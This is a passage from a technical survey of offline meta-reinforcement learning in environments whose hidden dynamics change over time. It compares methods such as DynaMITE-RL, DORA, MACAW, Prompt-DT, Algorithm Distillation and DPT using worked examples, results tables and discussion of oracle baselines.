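KL(q(zⁱ | τⁱ) ‖ p(zⁱ | zⁱ⁻¹)),

where a recurrent network computes the prior from the earlier latents. This resembles Ada-Diffuser's learned prior, except that LILAC has one latent per episode and Ada-Diffuser has one per time step.

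At the start of each episode, LILAC's recurrent network forecasts the latent, and the policy uses that forecast until the episode ends. Suppose the push has a correlation of 0.9 between episodes and the agent inferred the previous episode's push exactly. The forecast then has an error variance of 0.76, so the per-step cost is 1.76 from the first step, compared with 5 without a forecast. That cost stays the same however long the episode lasts, whereas an agent that also updated on its readings would reach 1.19 after four of them. LILAC trains its policy on latents inferred from complete episodes, which does little to teach the policy to allow for forecasting errors.

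An offline learner could train the same latent model from a log that keeps episodes in their original order. A log that has been shuffled or sorted by task would not show how one context leads to the next.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Datasets with Structured Non-Stationarity* (Ackermann, Osa and Sugiyama, 2024) uses logs that do keep this order, collected over a long period in which wear and tear slowly changes the dynamics or the reward. The method infers the hidden parameter from the history of trajectories with contrastive predictive coding, which introduced the InfoNCE loss, and conditions the policy on predictions of the parameter.

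Contrastive prediction suits slow drift because it trains the encoder to keep information that helps identify later data, and the noise in one episode doesn't help. As with other contrastive losses, however, the encoder could track the behaviour policy's habits instead of the wear if the policy also changed slowly during those months.

### Sessions within an episode

*DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) allows the context to change during an episode, which is split into sessions with a constant context. At every step the session ends with some probability, and the next context depends on the previous one. The agent doesn't observe when a session ends, so the encoder outputs both a belief about the context and a probability that the session has ended.

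DynaMITE-RL changes VariBAD in three ways:

- The encoder receives its final belief from the previous session, and the KL term compares the new belief with a learned prior that depends on the previous context.
- The decoder reconstructs only the transitions of the current session, as marked by the predicted session endings. VariBAD's single latent would have to explain several contexts.
- A consistency loss penalises the encoder when its belief moves away from the belief it will hold at the end of the session.

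The consistency loss is based on the idea that evidence accumulates while the context is constant, which is true on average but not at every step. In the push example, suppose a session gives the readings 1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. The KL divergence between the exact belief and the final belief is 1.02 nats after the first reading and 1.10 nats after the second, so the loss penalises an encoder that does exact Bayesian inference. The effect is small here, and the loss may still help a network that is far from exact.

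For the offline test, Liang and colleagues recorded trajectories from a policy that knew the goal, then trained the agent on them with implicit Q-learning. They averaged returns over five seeds.

| Method | Robot arm, moving target | Half-cheetah, direction | Half-cheetah, speed | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOReL | −102.0 | −245.0 | −354.0 | 72.5 |
| DynaMITE-RL without latent dynamics | −95.0 | −244.0 | −342.0 | 74.1 |
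| DynaMITE-RL without consistency loss | −33.2 | −206.0 | −212.0 | 105.8 |
| DynaMITE-RL | −15.5 | −154.0 | −156.0 | 225.5 |
| DynaMITE-RL with a transformer encoder | −8.4 | −132.0 | −144.0 | 242.5 |
| Oracle given the goal | −4.8 | −112.0 | −132.2 | 245.3 |

DynaMITE-RL comes close to the oracle's performance when it models how the context changes and uses a transformer encoder. Without a model of these changes, it does little better than BOReL, which assumes a fixed context.

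The test favours a method that learns the pattern of changes, because the pattern is regular. On the half-cheetah, the target speed in session i is 1.5 + 1.5 sin(0.2i), and a 400-step episode has about four changes. If the count restarts with each episode, as the paper's notation suggests, the target climbs from 1.5 to about 2.6 in much the same way each time. The formal model also redraws the robot's state from the starting distribution whenever a session ends, so a sudden jump in posture can reveal a change that the agent is not told about. A real robot would get no such signal when the wind or friction changed.

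Liang and colleagues also varied how often the target speed changed, using policies trained online. As changes became more frequent, VariBAD's returns fell sharply and DynaMITE-RL's fell less. When the context changed at every step, the two performed about equally.

### Forecasting a sensor offset

A hidden change can also affect what the agent observes without changing the dynamics. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studies sensors that drift out of calibration. In episode j the agent observes o = s + bʲ, where s is the true state and the offset bʲ is constant within the episode but follows an arbitrary time series across episodes. The logged data come from a period without offsets.

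In the one-dimensional example without a push, an agent that acts on the faulty sensor's reading plays a = −s − b, and the next state is −b + ε. The offset therefore hurts performance exactly as much as a hidden push of the same size. But the offset cancels in o′ − o − a, which equals ε, so an encoder that infers the context from states and actions would learn nothing about b.

The method, FORL, uses two other sources of information. One is the record of earlier offsets, which the agent receives periodically, for instance when an engineer recalibrates the sensors. Lag-Llama, a forecasting model pre-trained on many time series, uses this record to predict the offsets of the coming episodes without further training.

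The other source is the layout of the environment. If a robot in a maze moves north for three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall. A diffusion model trained on the log generates candidate states that fit the recent actions and changes in observation. FORL uses only the forecast until it has enough steps for the diffusion model, then combines the forecast states with the candidates by matching them in each dimension.

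Ada and colleagues added offsets from real-world time series to standard offline benchmarks, where FORL consistently beat the competing methods. Its performance declined gradually as the researchers scaled the offsets up from zero. FORL needs no variation in its training log, a large practical advantage, but this works only because the dynamics and reward stay the same. Its forecasts also depend on occasional measurements of the true offsets, which the other methods in this section don't need.

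### DORA: reading the last eight steps

Zhang and colleagues designed DORA for dynamics that change unpredictably within an episode, so it relies on inferring the new context quickly rather than predicting it in advance.

Its encoder is a recurrent network that reads the last eight states and actions and outputs a two-dimensional latent. Because of this short window, transitions from before a context change can affect the latent for at most eight steps. The encoder trains on a log divided by task, with 10 training tasks per environment. After it converges, the conservative algorithm CQL trains the policy on states with the latent appended.

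The contrastive part of the loss is an InfoNCE loss that compares a window's latent zᵢ with a running average z̄ⱼ for each task j, using the score exp(−‖zᵢ − z̄ⱼ‖²/α). With running averages, the learner does not have to encode a fresh window from every task at each update.

The second part is meant to remove information about the behaviour policy. Zhang and colleagues want a small mutual information I(Z;A) between the latent and the logged actions, and they start from a valid bound:

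I(Z;A) ≤ E[KL(p(z | A) ‖ t(z))], for any fixed distribution t.

They then use the encoder's output after the previous step as t, and its output after the current step in place of p(z | A). The penalty is the sum over the window of

KL(q(z | τ up to t) ‖ q(z | τ up to t − 1)).

### Does the penalty remove policy information?

The bound no longer holds after the substitutions, because it requires a t that doesn't depend on the actions, and the encoder's previous output depends on earlier actions. The current output also depends on the newest state, which contains the evidence about gravity or damping. Zhang and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that this state comes from the environment and not from the behaviour policy. That is a reason to keep the state's influence on the latent, but the penalty applies to that influence along with everything else.

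VariBAD's loss contains the same expression, as a penalty for changing a belief. In the push example, suppose an encoder computes the exact belief about a constant push from eight readings, so its latent contains no information about the policy. Its expected penalty over the eight steps is ½ log 33, or about 1.75 nats, which is exactly the information the readings give about the push. An encoder that learned nothing from the readings would incur no penalty. The penalty therefore limits information from every source, and the contrastive loss determines which information the encoder keeps. If a task's controller is easier to recognise than its gravity, the penalty does not favour gravity.

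The penalty encourages a latent that changes little as each transition arrives. The ablations fit this reading. With the penalty, the latents for different gravities form a line ordered from weak to strong, whereas without it, tasks with similar gravity no longer lie near each other. This ordering should help a policy interpolate to unseen gravities, and the benefit need not depend on the behaviour policy.

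Zhang and colleagues also removed the penalty in three environments, and returns fell in all three. Very small and very large penalty weights lowered returns too.

They tested policy independence more directly by training two imitation policies on the logs of different training tasks and running both under five unseen dynamics. The latents clustered by dynamics, not by policy. This is good evidence that the output of DORA's encoder depends little on which policy is acting, at least for these two policies. But they ran the test only on the full method, so it doesn't show that the penalty is responsible. The data may also have contributed, because each log came from an agent's replay buffer and so included early exploration, which may weaken the link between behaviour and task.

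The smoothing penalty need not make the latent slow to react, because it compares successive outputs within a single window, and during use the encoder reads each new window from scratch. In plots of single episodes, DORA's latent followed almost every change in the dynamics promptly.

### DORA's results

The tests multiply gravity, joint damping or torso mass by 1.5 to the power μ. In training and in-range tests, μ lies between −1.5 and 1.5, which gives multipliers from 0.54 to 1.84. Out-of-range tests widen the multiplier range to 0.48–2.07, so the extrapolation is modest. No method could collect trajectories in advance. A score of 0 matches the lowest return in the environment's log, and 100 matches the highest.

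The table gives average scores over five seeds when the parameter takes a new value every 50 steps, drawn from the whole range.

| Environment and parameter | DORA | Offline ESCP | CORRO | FOCAL | Prompt-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, gravity | 71.6 | 65.4 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 23.5 |
| Half-cheetah, damping | 91.8 | 80.7 | 52.4 | 37.3 | 20.2 |
| Half-cheetah, torso mass | 60.1 | 54.0 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 33.8 |
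| Double pendulum, gravity | 97.1 | 85.9 | 69.7 | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| Walker, gravity | 40.5 | 27.3 | 33.6 | 17.9 | 14.5 |
| Hopper, gravity | 49.7 | 54.3 | 53.3 | 21.1 | 15.9 |

Zhang and colleagues adapted Offline ESCP from an online method built for sudden changes. It came closest to DORA overall, and both it and CORRO beat DORA on the hopper. The standard deviations are large, at 24 points for DORA on the hopper and 19 on the walker, so several of these gaps are uncertain. Prompt-DT is a transformer designed to be prompted with a short, successful trajectory from the task. Its scores were low partly because the test didn't provide one.

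The next table shows the scores Zhang and colleagues report for a fixed parameter, first in range and then out of range.

| Environment and parameter | DORA | Offline ESCP | CORRO | FOCAL | Prompt-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, gravity | 86.3 / 70.1 | 78.2 / 64.3 | 56.7 / 38.7 | 52.0 / 42.8 | 49.6 / 30.2 |
| Half-cheetah, damping | 97.9 / 77.5 | 93.9 / 73.6 | 53.8 / 43.1 | 39.4 / 27.4 | 44.0 / 30.8 |
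| Half-cheetah, torso mass | 61.6 / 61.6 | 56.2 / 56.5 | 51.9 / 50.9 | 39.4 / 38.1 | 45.3 / 34.0 |
| Double pendulum, gravity | 100.1 / 98.1 | 96.6 / 86.0 | 76.8 / 57.2 | 75.0 / 29.5 | 34.7 / 20.9 |
| Walker, gravity | 66.9 / 43.3 | 52.8 / 35.6 | 44.5 / 29.0 | 17.2 / 12.7 | 26.1 / 18.9 |
| Hopper, gravity | 74.7 / 71.5 | 78.7 / 72.0 | 76.7 / 16.7 | 34.1 / 13.0 | 42.4 / 33.5 |

DORA again leads everywhere except on the hopper. Its out-of-range score there is practically tied with that of offline ESCP.

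Combining the two tables gives a rough estimate of how much the changes themselves lower the score. In the test with changes, five sixths of the parameter values are in range and one sixth out of range. Weighting the fixed-parameter scores in those proportions gives DORA an expected score of about 84 on the half-cheetah with varying gravity if the changes had no effect, but it scored 72. The expected and actual scores are 63 and 40 on the walker, and 74 and 50 on the hopper. In the other three environments, the loss is less than 3 points. The walker and the hopper can fall over, and a fall during the few steps when the window mixes old and new dynamics ends the episode.

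By the same estimate, offline ESCP lost about 9 points on the pendulum and 10 on the half-cheetah with varying damping, where DORA lost under 3. These gaps are the clearest signs that DORA's encoder adapts faster.

Windows of 4, 8 and 16 steps gave similar returns. In the push example, 4 and 8 readings also have similar costs, but 16 is noticeably worse. The simulator adds no noise to the dynamics, so a few transitions may identify the parameter, and a recurrent network can give older transitions less weight.

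### Expired context and recovery time

Average returns do not show how an agent behaves just after a change. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that adapt by reading their history, without updating their weights. They argue that evidence in a changing environment stays valid only for a time. A piece of context is valid if the agent decides better with it than without it under current conditions. Validity does not depend on age alone. If the push alternates between +1 and −1, readings from two sessions ago become useful again when the push returns to its old value, but an eight-step window has already discarded them.

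Run and Ding also ask whether the training data contain cases where useful context becomes misleading. DORA's training data contain none, because every training window comes from one task. After a change, the encoder receives a mix of old and new transitions, which it never trained on, until the old ones leave the window. DynaMITE-RL trains on episodes that contain changes, so its encoder can learn to discount transitions from before a change. If the log is divided by task, a learner could imitate such episodes by joining segments from two tasks, although the state would jump at the join.

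For testing, they recommend several measures beyond the average return:

- Recovery time is the number of steps after a change until the agent's return, averaged over a short window, reaches a chosen fraction of an oracle's.
- Dynamic regret is the total shortfall from an oracle that always knows the current environment.
- Stale-context sensitivity is the drop in return when the tester adds outdated transitions to a valid context.

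The definition of recovery time works only when returns are positive. In the push example, the oracle's average reward is −1 per step, and 90% of that is −0.9, which is better than the oracle itself can achieve. A fixed margin avoids this problem. With a margin of 0.5 below the oracle's average reward, a window of four readings recovers in 4 steps, a window of eight in 7 and a window of 50 in 38. To measure sensitivity in the same example, four current readings give an average reward of −1.25 per step, and adding four from before the jump lowers it to about −3.1.

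Zhang and colleagues plot how quickly DORA's latent responds, but their tables report return only as an average over the episode. The tables therefore cannot show whether the losses on the walker and hopper come from slow recovery or from falls.

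## Meta-learning without a separate context model

The methods described so far train an encoder to summarise the context, but an agent can also adapt without one. Gradient-based meta-learning updates the policy's weights using data from the new task. In-context methods use a sequence model that takes the history as input and keeps its weights fixed during adaptation.

### Storing the context in the weights

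The standard gradient-based recipe is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. For task i with loss Lᵢ and initial weights θ, the inner update is

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

and the outer update moves the initial weights so that the loss after the inner step falls:

θ ← θ − β Σᵢ ∇_θ Lᵢ(θᵢ′).

The outer gradient passes through the inner step, so training needs second derivatives and is expensive. During use, only the inner update remains.

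In the push example, let the policy be a = −s + θ, where θ is a single weight. Given a reading y of the push, the estimated cost is (θ + y)², and its gradient is 2(θ + y). The pushes average zero, so the best initial weight is 0, and one inner step of size α changes it to θ′ = −2αy. The expected cost is lowest when α = 0.4. A reading of 3 then moves the weight to −2.4, which exactly cancels the push that Bayes' rule estimated earlier. A gradient step of the right size can therefore infer the context and store the estimate in the weight.

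### MACAW

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting*, adapted this recipe to logged data. Q-learning doesn't suit the inner loop, because it needs many updates to carry a reward back to earlier states. Their method, MACAW, instead uses R(s, a), the return recorded in the log after action a. Each training step works as follows:

1. The value network V takes a gradient step on (V(s) − R(s, a))², using a batch from one task.
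2. The policy takes a gradient step on −log π(a | s) · exp((R(s, a) − V(s))/T), where T is a constant. This is the weighted imitation of implicit Q-learning, with the recorded return in place of Q.
3. The outer update tests both adapted networks on a different batch from the same task and adjusts their initial weights.

In the inner loop, the policy loss in step 2 produces the same gradient for an action that is 1 away from the policy's choice and has a weight of 1 as for an action 0.1 away with a weight of 10. MACAW therefore also trains the policy network, in the inner loop only, to predict R(s, a) − V(s), so that the gradient differs between the two cases. This addition mattered most when the adaptation data came from poor policies. With near-expert data, the states that the expert visited were already enough to identify the task.

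Each training task needs its own log. Mitchell and colleagues trained agents on each task and used their entire replay buffers, which held between 1 and 2.5 million steps for the simulated walking robots. At test time, MACAW received 256 transitions from the new task. These came from an agent trained on that task, so a practitioner with such data might already have a usable policy. The table shows the average return after adapting to those transitions, and after the agent collected more data and kept training.

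| Hidden factor | 256 logged transitions | 10,000 further steps | 20,000 further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, target speed | −121.6 | −64.0 | −60.5 |
| Ant, direction | 251.9 | 370.2 | 376.5 |
| Walker, physical parameters | 324.9 | 286.0 | 296.9 |

Further training helped when the reward varied and hurt when the dynamics varied. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the changing dynamics made the walker harder to fine-tune, but results from one environment aren't enough to establish that.

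An agent that adapts by updating its weights is running an ordinary learning algorithm, so it can in principle keep improving on a task unlike any in training. The evidence for this is modest. When MACAW was trained on target speeds from 0 to 2 and tested on speeds from 2 to 3, its return rose from −323 to −279 with 20,000 further steps, and only to −272 with 200,000.

### Why weight updates suit few-shot tests

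Weight updates work well when the agent receives a batch of data from a task that then stays fixed. One update adds little overhead if the policy runs for thousands of steps afterwards.

If the context changes every 50 steps, 256 transitions span about five contexts. In the push example, suppose a batch of 250 readings covers five equally long sessions, including the present one. The best single gradient step on their average leaves a cost of about 4.2, compared with 5 for ignoring the push. Using only the last few transitions avoids this mixing, but a gradient step on so little data can damage the policy, as noted earlier.

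The other problem is specific to MACAW's loss. The return that follows an action is complete only when the episode ends, so the agent can't compute the loss for its latest actions. A return that spans a change also mixes rewards from two contexts.

### Prompt-DT: reading a demonstration

In-context methods avoid these updates. RL², an early example, trains a recurrent network by online reinforcement learning to maximise the return over several consecutive episodes, so that its hidden state carries information from one episode to the next. Later methods replaced online training with supervised learning on logged data.

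*Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) builds on the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions from past states, past actions and the return still to be earned. Its method, Prompt-DT, places a short piece of another trajectory from the same task before this sequence. Training requires a log divided by task and teaches the model to predict the logged actions. At test time the model receives a demonstration from the new task, its own last 20 steps and a target return that the user chooses.

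Very short prompts are enough. On the half-cheetah with a hidden target speed, the return was −45 with a two-step prompt and −34 with a 40-step prompt. On the ant with a varying direction, the return was 410 with two steps and 324 with 40, perhaps because the longer prompts included some poor episodes.

The push example suggests why so little data can be enough. A single state–action pair from an expert who feels the push reveals it, so the model can identify the task from the expert's behaviour alone. This fails when the prompt comes from someone else. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a model trained on expert data did well with expert or medium-quality prompts and badly with random ones, while a model trained on random data gained nothing from better prompts.

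Prompt-DT also depends on the target return. In a noisy environment, a high logged return may be due to luck, and the model will still learn to imitate the actions that preceded it.

### Algorithm Distillation: imitating a learning process

A demonstration shows what good behaviour looks like but not how to discover it. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on learning histories instead. A learning history is everything that one reinforcement learning agent did on one task while it was being trained, in order, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. The loss is

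−Σₜ log p(aₜ | history before t, current observation).

Because the recorded agent improves over time, the transformer must predict a slightly better policy than the one in the recent history to predict the agent's next action, and it therefore learns to improve on that policy.

At test time, the context starts empty and fills with the agent's own transitions. In three grid-based navigation tests, the model matched RL² trained online for a billion steps. In a three-dimensional maze, it came within 13% of RL². One of the grid tests had 6,561 possible combinations of a hidden key and door. The model trained on fewer than 2,000 of these and was still close to optimal when tested on mostly unseen combinations.

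A version trained only on expert trajectories failed to explore in most settings. When both models started from a mediocre policy's data, the expert version roughly maintained that policy, while Algorithm Distillation improved it until it was near-optimal.

The context has to be long enough to show improvement. Learning began to appear when the context covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. Four episodes of 50 steps, with three tokens per step, make 600 tokens. Four episodes of 1,000 steps, the usual length for simulated robots, would make 12,000. A standard transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length, so the longer context would need about 400 times as much computation.

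The method also adapts slowly. Laskin and colleagues ran each grid test for 1,000 episodes and kept the task fixed throughout. A model that imitates gradual improvement over episodes is of little use when the wind changes every 50 steps.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed the target from the logged action to the best one. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, contains

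- a set D of transitions from one task,
- a query state s, drawn separately, and
- the action that the optimal policy for that task takes in s.

The model predicts the optimal action from s and D. At test time, it can either receive D from a log and take the most likely action, or start with an empty D, sample its actions and add each finished episode to D.

DPT performed well even when its context came from poor behaviour. In a 10 × 10 dark room with a hidden goal, datasets of random behaviour had an average return of 1.1. With one of these datasets as context, DPT achieved a return of 61.5 on goals it had not seen in training.

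Lee and colleagues also tested hidden dynamics. They fixed the goal and shuffled the effects of the five actions, so that "left" might move the agent up. On each of 20 unfamiliar shufflings, DPT behaved optimally when given 100 logged transitions, with a return of 83. This inference is easy because trying an action once reveals its effect, but DPT still inferred the dynamics without being given a latent variable to represent them.

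Optimal actions can be difficult to obtain. In a simulator, the designers can often compute them, but with only logged data, the learner first has to train a good policy for each task. Lee and colleagues tried a version of this in which agents trained online with a standard algorithm supplied both the contexts and the action labels. This version performed about as well as the original method.

### Why the transformer behaves like posterior sampling

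Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, DPT acts like posterior sampling, the strategy that PEARL uses to explore. The core of the argument is short. Let p(M | D) be the probability of task M given the data D, and let π*_M be the optimal policy for M. A model that fits its training data perfectly outputs

p(a | s, D) = Σ_M p(M | D) · π*_M(a | s).

An agent that draws M from p(M | D) and then follows π*_M chooses action a with exactly this probability.

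In the push example, after one reading of 3, the belief about the push has mean 2.4 and variance 0.8. A perfectly trained DPT therefore outputs a Gaussian over actions with mean −s − 2.4 and variance 0.8. Sampling an action from this Gaussian is the same as sampling a push from the belief and acting on it, and taking the most likely action is the same as acting on the belief's mean.

The theorem needs the model to fit the training distribution exactly, which no finite network does. Its other conditions say more about practice.

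In episodes with more than one step, the model can differ from posterior sampling, which commits to one task for the whole episode. If the model samples a fresh action at every step, it may head for one goal and then turn towards another. Lee and colleagues restore the equivalence by also giving the model the states visited and actions taken so far in the episode. They train it on sequences of states labelled with optimal actions, so it uses its own earlier actions as clues to which task it has drawn. The version they tested in the dark room omits this history, so the equivalence theorem describes it only approximately.

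Another condition, which the paper calls compliance, restricts how the contexts were collected. Each action in D may depend on the data observed so far but not on the hidden task directly. By Bayes' rule, p(M | D) is proportional to

p(M) × (probability of each outcome in M) × (probability of each action in M).

Under compliance, the last factor is the same for every task and cancels, so only the environment's responses count as evidence about the task. Data from an expert who feels the push violates compliance, because the expert's actions reveal the push. Compliance therefore rules out the shortcut behind context shift, which is identifying the task from the actions in the data.

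When the condition holds, any two ways of collecting contexts lead to the same trained model, provided they can produce the same datasets. This makes the model independent of the behaviour policy without a penalty such as CSRO's. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), which treats DPT as one case of a broader theory, also finds that DPT's target does not depend on the algorithm that collected the context, although other targets generally do.

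Ordinary logs often fail the test. If D is a random sample from an agent's replay buffer, the agent's late actions reflect what it learned from thousands of earlier transitions missing from D, so those actions still carry information about the task. The successful experiment with contexts from trained agents used this kind of sampling, which suggests that mild violations can be harmless.

The paper also bounds regret, the total return lost compared with the optimal policy. For K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the expected regret is at most of the order of

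C · H^(3/2) · S · √(AK),

ignoring logarithmic factors. C is the largest ratio between a task's probability in testing and its probability in training. If training covered pushes between −2 and 2 and the test push is 5, C is infinite and the bound promises nothing.

A sequence model can thus infer the context without an explicit latent variable. Its output reflects only the part of the belief about the context that affects the best action, a limit similar to that of PEARL's critic-trained encoder. The model is also harder to check, because researchers can compare an encoder's z directly with the true wind but would have to search a sequence model's internal activations for an estimate of it.

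### Combining a transformer with a latent

Training a transformer to predict actions only indirectly teaches it how the environment responds. *Meta-DT* (2024), a hybrid, adds a direct objective by learning a task latent with a world model, which predicts the environment's responses, and giving the latent to a Decision Transformer as an additional input. In the push example, the latent would have to capture c for the world model to predict s′, even if the logged actions did not depend on the push.

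*Contextual Transformer for Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier hybrid, the Contextual Meta Transformer. It encodes a trajectory from the same task into a prompt and trains the encoder with an InfoNCE loss over tasks. A second transformer uses the prompt to predict actions, states and rewards. The agent fills its context while acting, so it needs no demonstration.

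These hybrids bring back the latent's weaknesses, including context shift. Wang and colleagues got small gains from improving Meta-DT's latent, which suggests that the latent's benefit may be limited.

### Planning and value learning from the history

A model that imitates logged actions is limited to what the policies that produced the log did well. I-TAP, the method in *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), therefore searches for better actions at each decision. It compresses an observation and several consecutive actions into a short stack of discrete codes. A transformer learns to predict the next stack from a short history, so it both proposes action sequences and predicts their results. A tree search compares the proposals' predicted returns, and the agent executes the first action of the best one.

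The codes describe actions and outcomes, so the transformer has to infer the hidden context from the history. Luo and colleagues tested this on simulated robots whose hidden dynamics differed between episodes, and I-TAP matched or outperformed strong offline methods. Luo and colleagues had to choose the history length carefully.

Another recent approach trains a value function using the Q-learning target, with the history in place of the state. In principle, this objective can reward an action for the information it provides. However, overestimation is a worse problem than in state-based offline Q-learning, because the agent may produce histories, as well as actions, that are not in the logged data.

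Run and Ding include such value-based agents in their survey, along with models trained on large datasets covering many tasks. They consider scale useful but insufficient for changing environments. Training on more tasks makes an unfamiliar push less likely, but a model can't learn to discard outdated context from histories that each come from one fixed task.

There is little evidence on how well in-context methods adapt to changed dynamics. The original tests of Prompt-DT and Algorithm Distillation varied goals and rewards. Zhang and colleagues later tested Prompt-DT under changing gravity, but without the demonstration it relies on. Experiments with shuffled actions for DPT and with robots for I-TAP did test hidden dynamics, but the dynamics stayed fixed within each episode.

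### The cost of rereading the history

A model that adapts through its history has to process that history again for each decision. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares this with keeping a fixed-size summary. Over T interactions, the memory needed for the full history grows in proportion to T, and the total reading grows in proportion to T². With a fixed-size summary, memory stays constant and total work grows in proportion to T. Over 1,000 steps, the full history requires about 500,000 reads of past transitions, while the summary requires 1,000 updates.

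Transformers can be explicitly constructed to store the state of two classical learning algorithms, one of them Q-learning, in a few vectors that the model updates as it goes. In the push example, the sum and count of the readings are enough. Such a summary need not describe the hidden context, but it serves the same purpose as a latent, so the computational burden of long histories pushes in-context methods back towards using one. A fixed window, like DORA's eight steps, also limits this burden by discarding older evidence.

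### What each family requires

| Family | What the log must contain | Task labels | During use | Cost of adapting | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (MACAW) | Transitions with recorded returns from each task | Yes | Updates the weights on a batch, 256 transitions in the tests | A forward and backward pass per update | A poor step damages the policy, or the batch mixes contexts |
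| Prompt-DT | Good trajectories from each task | Yes | Reads a demonstration and the last 20 steps | One short pass per action | Follows a bad prompt, or has no prompt |
| Algorithm Distillation | Complete learning histories in order | Only to keep histories separate | Reads its own last few episodes | One long pass per action | Adapts over many episodes |
| DPT | Transitions, and a near-optimal action for each query state | Yes | Reads a set of transitions | One pass over the set per action | Contexts reveal the expert, or the task is out of range |
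| Transformer with a task latent (Meta-DT) | Trajectories from each task | Yes | Infers a latent and reads recent history | An encoder pass and a transformer pass | The latent is wrong |
| Planning from history (I-TAP) | Trajectories in order, with rewards | No, if the context is fixed within an episode | Searches over predicted outcomes | Many predictions per decision | The search exploits model errors |
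| Value-trained in-context | Histories with rewards and varied actions | Only to keep histories separate | Picks actions with a high value given the history | One pass per action | Overestimates unlogged actions and histories |

The choice of method often depends on which logs a practitioner already has. Complete replay buffers like those of Mitchell and colleagues could provide training data for every method in the table, since the final agent for each task can also supply DPT's action labels. Expert trajectories suit Prompt-DT but lack the gradual improvement that Algorithm Distillation imitates. If the transitions are shuffled within each task, DPT can still use them as contexts, but methods that read ordered histories cannot.

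## Comparing the methods with each other and with oracles

A return of −73.5 on a simulated cheetah means little by itself, because it may be close to the best possible score or far from it. Researchers therefore compare a method with other methods and with reference policies that have access to more or less information than the agent. How useful these comparisons are depends on the choice of reference policy, how the other methods are implemented, and the logged data used to train them all.

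### What each reference point measures

A blind policy receives only the current state. In the push example, where s′ = s + a + c + ε and the hidden push c has variance 4, its cost is 5. A context method that cannot beat a blind policy either failed to infer the hidden variable or was tested where that variable hardly matters. Some baselines without a latent also receive past steps, so they are not blind. In the Ada-Diffuser experiments, Feng and colleagues gave all the half-cheetah planners the last 10 steps as input, so even those without a latent could pick up evidence about the wind.

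"Oracle" usually means a policy that is given the true context. In the push example, this policy has a cost of 1. If it has the same architecture as the context method and trains equally well, the gap between them measures what the agent loses by having to infer the context.

An expert trained on one task also has a cost of 1 in the example. On a robot, the expert usually has further advantages, because its whole network can specialise in one set of dynamics and it normally learns by interacting with the environment. The gap between a method and the expert therefore reflects errors in the inferred context, the difficulty of fitting many tasks into one policy, and the limits of the logged data.

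An encoder trained on true labels has access to them only during training. At test time it receives the same transitions as any other encoder, so after one transition in the push example its expected cost cannot fall below 1.8, the cost of acting on the exact belief. Comparing it with an encoder trained without labels shows whether the unsupervised loss missed information in the context window.

Finally, a model can receive the true future. Feng and colleagues used such a model only to measure inference, in the probe test described earlier. A model with the true future would be an unreasonable standard for control. In the push example, an agent that knew the next value of c + ε before acting could cancel both c and the noise, for a cost of 0.

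### Why a policy given the true context can lose

An ideal policy cannot do worse with more information, because it could ignore the extra input. A trained policy can.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind Prompt-DT, provide a useful test in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, although they trained their policies online and not from logs. Their simulators randomised body mass, joint damping, friction and motor strength. One baseline was Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA). In phase 1 of RMA, the policy receives a latent computed from the true parameters, so it is an oracle. In phase 2, an encoder learns to reproduce that latent from recent history. The table gives average returns over five sets of parameters from the training range. The blind policy was trained in the same randomised simulators.

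| Robot | Blind policy | RMA phase 1, true parameters | RMA phase 2, inferred from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1767 | 1800 | 1678 |
| Walker | 3170 | 3132 | 3194 |
| Half-cheetah | 4266 | 6713 | 6636 |
| Ant | 4730 | 3818 | 4108 |

Knowing the true parameters clearly helped only on the half-cheetah. On the ant, the oracle scored about 900 below the blind policy, although the oracle's standard deviation across parameter sets was about 1,500. In 20 further tests, most with unfamiliar or changing dynamics, phase 2 beat phase 1 nine times.

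When a blind policy matches an oracle, one likely cause is that the oracle is harder to train. The physical parameters add between 8 and 36 numbers to its input, and only some of them affect the best action. A match therefore doesn't necessarily mean that knowing the parameters is of little value.

The true parameters can also leave out useful information. Xu and colleagues point out that they are fixed labels, so they don't reflect momentary events such as a slipping foot. Suppose the noise in the push example still has variance 1 but now has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. A policy given only c still has a cost of 1. A policy that subtracts the latest reading, y = c + ε, cancels the push and most of the lingering noise, for a cost of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. This explanation suits an encoder that learns to predict the next state better than it suits phase 2 of RMA, where the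 encoder learns to copy a latent that depends only on the fixed parameters.

A hidden variable that changes over time raises a similar problem. In one of the cheetah tests, the wind is 5 + 5 sin(0.5t), so its strength is 5 both when it is rising and when it is falling. A planner that looks 16 steps ahead needs the direction of change as well as the current strength.

### Ada-Diffuser and its oracles

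Feng and colleagues compared Ada-Diffuser with other planners on the half-cheetah and the four-legged ant, using five random seeds. All the planners used the same basic diffusion settings, including a million training steps. Two of the other planners, Diffuser and Diffusion Forcing, have no latent. Diffuser removes noise from a whole trajectory at once, while Diffusion Forcing gives each time step its own noise level. They also added the context modules of DynaMITE-RL and LILAC to Diffusion Forcing. Higher returns are better, so a negative return is better the closer it is to zero.

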